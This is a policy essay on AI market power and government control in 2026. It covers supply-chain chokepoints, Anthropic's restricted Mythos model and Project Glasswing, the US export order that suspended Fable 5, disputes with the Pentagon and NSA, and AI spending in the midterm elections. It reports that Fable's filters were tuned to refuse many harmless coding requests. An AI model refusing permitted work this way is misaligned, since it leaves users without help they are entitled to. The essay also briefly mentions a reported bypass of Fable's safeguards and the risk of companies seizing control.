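### How a chokepoint gives a country leverage

Governments can use concentrated layers of the supply chain against each other. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

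The price rise itself did little harm to chipmakers. If a $1,000 chip contains $1 worth of gallium, a tenfold increase adds $9, or 0.9%, to its cost. But a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium cannot make the chip. Akimitsu therefore argues that the danger is losing the supply of such materials, not paying more for them. Competition law is of little use because an American authority can neither order a foreign government to sell nor create a second company that makes ASML's machines.

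A country can sometimes build its own supply. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost no gallium from it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. Private firms hesitate to start again because China could cut its price until they failed, so governments may have to guarantee them customers.

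The United States has comparable leverage over advanced chips, and Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Restricting chip sales also weakens that leverage. While US export rules limited sales, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, and Nvidia's market share there fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware. The US government allowed Nvidia to sell its stronger H200 chip to China in December 2025, and issued an export order on AI models themselves in June 2026.

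### What unequal access means for poorer countries

Most countries don't control a chokepoint in the AI supply chain that they could use in bargaining. According to IDC, the Middle East and Africa together spent $1.1 billion on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, more than triple the amount a year earlier. That is still only about 60 cents per person, compared with $200 in the United States.

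A country doesn't need its own data centres to use AI. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether people can get agents at all, how good the agents are and how many they can run. ChatGPT spread rapidly in low- and middle-income countries because anyone who can write a message can use it. Running a thousand agents at once is harder to afford, because each one adds to the bill. Governments might also restrict exports to weaker versions of their best agents, with less ability to plan or act alone. A small exporter in Kenya could then have a competent assistant but still negotiate against a buyer with better agents and many more of them.

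Cheap agents could still help poorer countries a great deal. They could give that exporter legal and accounting advice it could never afford from professionals, and help citizens claim public services. Sharp and colleagues stress that results also depend on skills and on how well agents fit into existing work, so benefits could differ even where access is equal.

Countries that export office work have more to lose. If an agent costs $2 an hour, it undercuts a call-centre worker who earns $4 in India as well as one who earns $20 in Ohio. An American client saves money by replacing either worker, but India loses export income and may pay a foreign company for the agents that replaced its workers. Manidis and Roberts expect profits in New York to replace work that was helping poor countries develop, while licensing rules and citizenship protect many workers in rich countries.

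Athey and Scott Morton suggest that such countries encourage several suppliers to enter, use access to their data as a bargaining tool and expand services such as health care and education, where displaced workers could be productive. Open-weight models would strengthen these countries' bargaining position, because a supplier cannot charge much more than the cost of switching to a free alternative. Their position weakens if they have meanwhile lost the people and firms that could do the work without the supplier.

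## Who may use the strongest models: Project Glasswing and the export order of June 2026

A supplier with few rivals can charge high prices or refuse to sell at all. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding security flaws to offer to the public, and gave access only to organisations it chose. In June the US government barred foreigners from using the model's successors, and the public everywhere lost access for 18 days.

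### The organisations Anthropic let in

Mythos Preview is a general model that Anthropic did not build specially for security work. It can understand and change complicated programs, so it is also good at finding their weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. An attacker could use such a model as easily as a defender, so Anthropic started a programme to let defenders use it first.

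Eleven organisations joined at the launch: the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, or up to about $2 million per organisation on average. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

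*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that members had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical by June 2, roughly 200 each. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, if they met its security requirements. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The programme was still tiny compared with the need. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the best security tools, and even if that meant only 200,000, the programme's 200 members would be 0.1% of them.

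In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone. Seven days later, on June 9, it released one to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards. It also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards as Claude Mythos 5, but only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

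The two announcements can be reconciled because Anthropic, which had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, gave up much of the precision for Fable. It designed the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a programmer asking for help with an ordinary bug may get a refusal.

Anthropic has since replaced most of the hand-picking with applications. Security teams can apply through its Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists through a similar one. Mythos 5.2 now costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to watch for misuse. Applicants can also ask for advanced security abilities on cheaper models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so access now depends more on whether Anthropic trusts a customer than on which model the customer uses.

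### The security case and its limits

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders can fix flaws. Suppose a company has 200 serious flaws and its engineers can fix five a week, so the work takes 40 weeks. If everyone gets the model on the first day, attackers can look for the same flaws throughout that time. If the company gets the model five months early, it can fix slightly more than half of them before the attackers begin.

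Anthropic agrees that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. It reports that members found 10,000 flaws but gives no matching figure for repairs, so it's hard to tell how much safer the programme made anyone. But the danger was real. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

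Some of the repairs helped companies outside the project. When programmers fix a flaw in Linux, every company that runs Linux can install the fix, whether or not Anthropic invited that company to take part. But JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and repairing its private code, such as its payment system, does not help a smaller bank's customers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could also learn what the model was capable of months before their smaller competitors.

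Some of the members, such as Amazon and Google, were also Anthropic's investors and suppliers. Anthropic still had good security reasons to include them, because so many other firms depend on their software, and an independent panel might well have drawn up a similar list. But a public agency usually has to give reasons to the applicants it rejects, and they can take it to court, whereas a bank that Anthropic rejects has no comparable rights.

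If repairs take months, the case for restricting Mythos Preview in April seems strong. The same argument gives much weaker support for letting the developer alone choose who could use the model. But no American agency had a procedure for making that choice in April, so the alternatives were to release the model to everyone or to withhold it from everyone, including defenders.

### Five months ahead of OpenAI

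In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI got there sooner, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on September 1 OpenAI announced its Astra model had reached the level of hacking ability it classes as critical. That was just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Since OpenAI may have matched Mythos Preview before Astra reached that level, five months is probably an upper limit for Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

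OpenAI's success gave companies that Anthropic had left out a second company to apply to, but OpenAI also limited the strongest abilities to trusted testers at first. An excluded bank, for example, still could not simply buy the product.

Attackers need a model that nobody supervises, such as an open-weight model. If open-weight models trail Mythos Preview by the six to seven months measured in October, anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model by about November. Glasswing's members would then have had around seven months to make repairs before that happened, and the 150 organisations invited in June would have had five.

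Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, scores 76.3% on one test of simulated attacks. Anthropic lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% and its own previous model, Mythos 5.1, at 61.7%. The companies used different tasks, so the comparison between them is rough. Each release can give approved customers a temporary advantage over others, and a company that stays on the approved list may gain this advantage repeatedly.

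### The order of June 12

On June 2, the Trump administration issued an executive order that set up a way for developers to work voluntarily with the government on the release of frontier models. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory export order. The table shows who could use Anthropic's two new models in June.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|---|
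| June 9 | A few Glasswing partners | The public worldwide | Anthropic |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody | Commerce Department barred foreigners; Anthropic shut off everyone |
| June 26 | About 100 US organisations | Nobody | Commerce Department |
| July 1 | US organisations approved on June 26 | The public worldwide | Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 |

The letter reached Anthropic on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for all customers. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable a greeting every minute. The model, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people,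 stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the finding minor and wrote that it had received only verbal evidence (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a different account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks considered the danger grave, and wrote that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused.

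Later tests support Anthropic's view of how serious the problem was, but Anthropic did most of the reporting on them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that was their view of the old safeguards, the shutdown was probably disproportionate. However, officials had less information on June 12, and nobody can take back a dangerous ability once attackers have used it. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export lawyer at Centre Law Group, defended the order on this ground, as a way to stop the export first and settle the technical argument later. This is a good reason for a shutdown of a few days, but a weaker one for keeping the public version offline for 18 days.

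Others suspected the government of holding a grudge, since Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the same administration, could not tell whether the order was part of a campaign against one company or a result of extreme caution about national security. Kahn also quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its product was.

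### Is using a model from abroad an export?

American export law covers technology as well as goods. If a company in California gives controlled technical plans to a French engineer in the next office, the law can treat this as an export to France, called a deemed export. The Commerce Department can also send a company a private letter requiring a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department has often used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

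The letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on June 16, cited two powers. One allows the department to put temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some factual basis for worrying about those services, but no precedent for using this power to cut off every foreigner, as the order did.

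The government's harder problem is that Anthropic doesn't send its model to anyone. The user types a question, and a computer in a data centre runs the model and sends back only the answer. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

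Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that a model's answers can be used to copy it. A rival developer could ask millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. But the essay points out that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly than a complete working program.

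Rozenshtein suggests instead that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to develop tools for a cyberattack. This argument avoids the problem of remote use because the user does receive the answer. But it would support a ban only on certain kinds of answers, while the letter covered both models in full. To justify blocking everything, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

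The government's claim to control all remote use looks weak on the published arguments. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada who used Fable, asked a court on June 23 to cancel the order. The government lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never have to decide whether it was lawful, and the department could try the same thing again.

### What Anthropic gave up to get its models back

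Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards and accepted that they would block more harmless coding requests. It also made four promises to the government:

- It will let officials test important new models and their safeguards before release, with Anthropic's engineers on hand.
- It will quickly tell them about serious misuse and new ways around the safeguards.
- It will provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.
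- It will help develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented much of this as a bargain. In exchange for the end of the licence requirement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company had already cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, so the new promises partly expanded work it was already doing.

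The more important concession was one of principle. No statute required a developer to get approval before releasing a model, yet Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous releases, but on the basis of outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. The order blocked Anthropic's models without that protection.

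The four promises are formally as voluntary as the industry's other safety commitments, but breaking them would be riskier because the government has shown how it can respond. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have endangered those plans.

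The order against Anthropic formally applied to two models, but within two weeks it seems to have influenced how a competitor released its own. On June 26 the competitor announced that it had shown its next models to the government before launch and, at the government's request, would offer them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step.

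### What customers abroad learned about dependence

Anthropic at first cut off all users, including Americans. But the 100 or so organisations that regained Mythos 5 on June 26 were all American. When Fable came back on July 1, Glasswing's partners abroad still had to wait for Washington's approval, though some ran infrastructure that Anthropic had judged important enough to protect. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the decision to withdraw the model was entirely American.

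Earlier export controls mostly covered chips and other computing hardware, as the Philippine Daily Inquirer's website pointed out in *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*. A country can keep using chips it has already bought if the seller's government later restricts sales, but a company that rents a model loses it when the service stops and keeps only what it has built around it.

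The practical damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Anthropic told Fable's users in an error message to switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Switching could still take work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to also look for the models in their sales systems and programming tools, and to check whether their contracts and data rules allowed a replacement. Firms with foreign employees in the United States had the same problem as firms abroad.

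A backup is worth paying for only if such orders come often enough. Suppose a Canadian company loses $10,000 a day when its AI service is down. A repeat of the June outage would cost it $180,000. Keeping a tested backup ready for $60,000 a year would pay for itself if the company expects an outage that long at least once every three years.

The choice of backup matters as much as the price. Another American developer's model would have been enough in June, when the order covered only Anthropic, but it would be useless if the US government restricted frontier models in general. An open-weight model on the company's own computers would keep running in either case, but would usually be some months behind the best. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, said the order would also make investors wonder whether American AI companies were safe investments. For a foreign customer, the safest response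 to the order may be to buy less from the United States. The administration is unlikely to have intended this, since it wants American AI to lead the world.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Earlier that year, Anthropic and the government had fought over what the government itself could do with Claude. Anthropic's terms for national security customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require that its contracts allow any lawful use. He gave Amodei a deadline of February 27, and Anthropic refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

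President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", a label that bars a product from military systems. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Two courts have since ruled differently on separate parts of this campaign. On August 27 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the wider blacklist, including the order to all agencies and the ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain under a 2018 procurement law.

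Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says Lin distinguished between rejecting a supplier's terms, which any customer may do, and using other government powers to punish the supplier for them. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions. It lost a customer, and for some months much more, but the government did not obtain the uses it had demanded.

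### The NSA and research on code-breaking

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, became involved even earlier in a model's development. In early December the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that any further work was to stay within a small team in close contact with the agency.

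*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has since disputed that it is slowing AI down. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, after private talks that began in the summer. One fear was that China might steal the results. VandeHei did not know whether all the companies had complied.

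On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They announced no pause, but they restricted access to the findings. They plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer encryption that does not share the weaknesses.

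The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026) had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* the day before the statement. She welcomed cooperation with security agencies and accepted that researchers should disclose dangerous results carefully, but objected to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is the standard view in her field.

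Goldwasser's distinction is harder to apply when a model makes the discoveries. Keeping a weakness secret protects the public only if the model cannot find it again for the next person who asks. The companies therefore have to restrict the model too, and they say they are adding safeguards to stop it from helping develop new attacks. These restrictions may make it harder for outside researchers to do the open testing that Goldwasser wants. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) makes a related complaint, that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

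VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, although he approves of the cooperation on encryption. If he is right, the June order was unusual mainly because it was public.

### Who controls a model: the developer or the government?

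A frontier model now reaches a customer only if neither its developer nor the US government objects. Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos Preview from nearly everyone, and the Commerce Department cut off everyone who was using Fable. When the government allowed access to Mythos 5 again in June, the organisations that got it back needed approval from both Anthropic and the government.

The government's veto is stronger because it overrides the developer's decision. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but obeyed it the same evening. This supports the research group Forethought's estimate that governments can stop companies from seizing control, at least while a company depends on courts, banks and staff in the country giving the orders.

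The government is much weaker when it wants a model to do something. It could not get Anthropic to accept its terms for military use in February, and in June it relied on Anthropic's engineers to build the safeguards it wanted. Officials also learned of the weaknesses in cryptography from the companies. A developer that knows more than its regulator can influence what the regulator worries about, even if the developer has to obey in the end.

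Shareholders and rivals put some pressure on Anthropic, but an organisation it refuses access has nowhere to appeal. The government answers to courts, but they took almost six months to give their first full judgment on the Pentagon's label, and the June order lasted less than three weeks. A law could require the government to publish its reasons, let outside experts examine the evidence and give the developer a quick hearing. Customers who lose access to a model should also be able to challenge the decision, and so should those to whom a developer never gives access.

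Neither veto lasts long, because once an open-weight model has the same ability, Anthropic can no longer choose who uses it and the Commerce Department has no company it can order to restrict access. If open models stay six or seven months behind, the security skills that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict today will be available to anyone by the summer of 2027.

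## Money and voters: AI in the 2026 US elections

AI companies have good reason to care who governs, because they can lose a product to a government order. Before the congressional elections of November 2026, political committees funded mainly by AI executives, investors and companies spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. They lost the competitive November race on which they spent the most, and on the same day voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The industry evidently gained less from its spending than it had hoped, but companies also influence politics in other ways.

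### Why market power leads companies into politics

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales describes a loop in which firms use money to gain political power and then use that power to make more money. He calls it the Medici vicious circle, after the family that ruled Florence.

Market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to influence government. A dominant firm has profits to spend, and it will probably still exist in ten years, so officials can believe it when it hints at a well-paid job later. It also has more to lose. A government can take little from a bakery that barely covers its costs, but a price cap, a break-up or a bill that gives the public a stake in AI firms could cost a monopolist billions. If the firm wins a law that keeps rivals out, its profits rise and it can spend more on influence next time. The East India Company received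 a 15-year charter in 1600 and used lobbying, bribes and a £3.2 million loan to the British Treasury to keep at least part of its trading monopoly until 1833.

Zingales thinks American companies have gained influence partly because industries now contain fewer firms with conflicting interests. AI developers still have such conflicts, and they spent millions against each other in 2026. The loop also fits the AI industry imperfectly because chip companies have the most market power, but the biggest known election donors were investors and an executive of a model developer. Model developers face far more competition than chip companies do.

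### Two rival networks

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the larger network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm, each gave the network $25 million, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state AI laws.

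Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions on condition that none of it goes to elections. Such a gift can still help a campaign indirectly, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for policy work can spend other donors' money on candidates.

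Either network's programme could also protect its backers' market position. Suppose a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much in under three hours, while a start-up with $30 million in the bank might have to close. A national standard would spare developers from following many different state laws, and a weak standard would also spare them from the strict ones. Zingales's loop can operate even if both sides sincerely believe in their policies.

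The table shows some of the main contests, with figures from Sataua.

| Race | Network | Position | Spending | Candidate's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future | Against Alex Bores | $8.1 million | Lost |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First | For Alex Bores | About $15 million | Lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | For Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
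| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (Republican) | $0.59 million | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $0.26 million | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First | For Scott Singer (Republican) | $0.86 million | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $0.27 million | Won |

The two networks spent almost 30% of all the money on their fight over Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Estimates of their combined spending on him range from Sledge's $21.3 million to the $27 million that Fortune (2026) reported in June. Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, although Public First had spent about twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he told both companies on election night that he would not take his cues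 from them. For this reason, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) rejected the idea that the result simply showed AI money working.

The fight could still influence people who never face such a campaign. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it may attract $8 million in attack ads, but also $15 million in support. The industry's split therefore weakens the threat.

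### Easy wins and expensive losses

CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported in the primaries had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. A committee can easily achieve such a record by supporting mostly likely winners. If it supports 25 certain winners and five candidates with even chances, it should expect about 92% of them to win, even if its money changes no votes.

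The cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake was the model for the AI networks, has used this strategy for years. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI committees did no better in competitive races, where most of their money went to losing candidates.

After the New York primary, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not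 working.

One likely reason for the retreat is that the support had become a liability. Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. A month earlier, *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) had reported that even the industry's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. In the March Illinois primaries, AI and cryptocurrency groups had run advertisements that only occasionally alluded to their industries (Fortune, 2026). That tactic works less well when opponents campaign mainly on where the money comes from.

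Democrats won control of Congress, and in the closest races most Republicans lost whether their AI money came from Leading the Future or from Public First. A general swing toward the Democrats would produce this pattern, so it would be a mistake to attribute all these defeats to voters' dislike of AI. Public First also deserves little credit for Ricketts's victory, since Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, about 50 times what Public First spent supporting him.

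The industry had also become more partisan than companies usually like to be. Pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). On Newsweek's scale of attitudes to data centres, from 1 for sceptics to 5 for boosters, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 and Democrats, who now control both chambers, averaged 1.97.

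### Influence that doesn't depend on winning elections

Zingales suggests measuring corporate power by what companies get rather than by what they spend. Google spent only $16 million on lobbying in 2014, a tiny fraction of its revenue. In 2013, regulators had dropped a competition case against it even though their own staff had found that it broke the law. By that standard, the AI committees' $79 million is little evidence for or against the industry's power. It is about 0.3% of what Anthropic and OpenAI earned in a single quarter, so the industry could easily spend far more.

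Some AI donors presumably want access to whoever wins, since their donations make little sense as attempts to change the result. Citation Needed, White's project, lists direct contributions from AI companies and executives in races where AI super PACs stayed out. They gave $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, both of whom were certain to keep their seats. In North Carolina's Senate race, they gave money to both candidates.

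Company heads can also get a hearing without donating. At the G7 summit in June, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis sat on either side of President Trump, while Amodei sat next to France's President Macron, according to *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026). Such access gives a company a chance to make its case, but it doesn't give it control over the decision. That same month, the US government forced Anthropic to shut down its two newest models.

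Leading the Future's central demand is that Congress override state AI laws, and whether Congress does so will be a better test. If a Congress led by Democrats passed a weak national standard after these results, that would strongly support Zingales's view that companies can prevail without visible electoral success. If the states keep their laws, the loop will have failed to start on the issue where the industry spent the most.

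### Forty votes against data centres

Local voters could limit the industry more directly, through ballot measures. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict data centre construction. The news outlet Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents elsewhere objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

The score of 40 to 1 probably exaggerates how hostile the country is, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. But national polls also show hostility. Rouhandeh cites a September survey in which more than 75% of Americans had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, and reports that seven in ten oppose building data centres locally. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that anger about data centres helped Democrats in important races.

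Zingales's theory helps explain why the industry did so badly on this issue. He argues that companies often prevail cheaply because the public is disorganised, but a data centre leads its neighbours to organise. If it adds $300 a year to the electricity bills of 5,000 households, each has a good reason to vote. A federal competition rule that saved 130 million households $5 a year would be worth over 400 times as much in total, but hardly anyone would attend a meeting to save $5. Voters may therefore be a strong check on where companies build, but a much weaker one on who may use a model or how much it costs.

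Dayen points out that losing political power can also reduce economic power. If towns keep refusing data centres, developers will have less computing power to sell. But a town that votes against a data centre to protect its water and air may also help the largest companies, because the vote can leave a small cloud company with nowhere to build while Amazon and Google keep their existing sites.

### Advertisements made with AI

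Candidates and their supporters also used AI to make campaign advertisements on every kind of issue. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported in November that they had spent $187 million promoting these advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. This is separate from the AI industry's $79 million. Most of it paid for showing the advertisements to voters, so AI companies probably received little of it. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran about 90% of the advertisements.

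Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage with generated pictures, while others made deepfakes, such as one of a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported that more than 70% of them had no AI disclosure. The omission hardly matters for a generated picture of a wheat field, but viewers of the Texas monologue needed to know that the candidate had never said those words.

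Cheaper production could in principle reduce the advantage of well-funded candidates. If an advertisement costs $50,000 to film, a candidate with $60,000 has only $10,000 left to show it. If AI makes it for $500, she has almost six times as much left. A candidate with $10 million saves less than 1% of her budget. But well-funded campaigns can use the same tools to make hundreds of versions for different audiences, and they can pay to show them more often. The Republicans' losses in November suggest that AI-made advertisements gave them no overwhelming advantage, though nobody knows how their candidates would have done without them.

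### Are AI companies the new railroads?

Zuckerman argues in *AI’s railroad to corruption* that the AI boom could bring back the politics of the Gilded Age, the late 19th century, when a few American industrialists became enormously rich and bribed politicians to protect their monopolies. He starts with an estimate that AI data centres will cost 3.63% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, while the railroads cost 2.24% a year from 1870 to 1890. Because the railroad boom lasted much longer, its total cost was about 45% of one year's GDP, while AI's would be about 29%.

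His argument depends more on who could afford to build. Railroads and frontier models both need so much capital that only a few companies can compete, and these companies can then pay for lawyers and lobbyists. A railroad company could make a farmer's land valuable or worthless by deciding where to put a station. Zuckerman argues that AI companies may gain a similar but less visible power as people come to rely on their models for information. A bust might not break up that power. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb failing rivals, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act first.

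Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, writes that AI is arriving in a country where wealth is already more concentrated than it was in the Gilded Age. He thinks the high taxes and strong competition policy of the 1950s would have contained much of the damage. How much the richest households gain from AI depends on how much capital they already own. If AI adds $1 trillion a year to capital income, the thousand richest households would gain $10 billion a year with 1% of all capital and $50 billion with 5%. The larger gain would give them more to spend on keeping their taxes low. Krugman does allow that AI itself might provoke a backlash against this concentration.

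The 2026 elections look like the start of such a backlash, and American voters are better equipped for one than they were in 1880. Congress banned corporations from giving money directly to federal candidates in 1907, although super PACs now offer a way around much of that ban. Later reformers also introduced the secret ballot and ballot initiatives, so opponents of data centres could use initiatives, which the railroads' opponents lacked. But those reforms came decades after the tracks were laid. Towns can bargain with AI companies now because the companies still need land, water and electricity, but the towns will have less leverage once the data centres are built.

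## Control by a few people: Forethought's estimate and its critics

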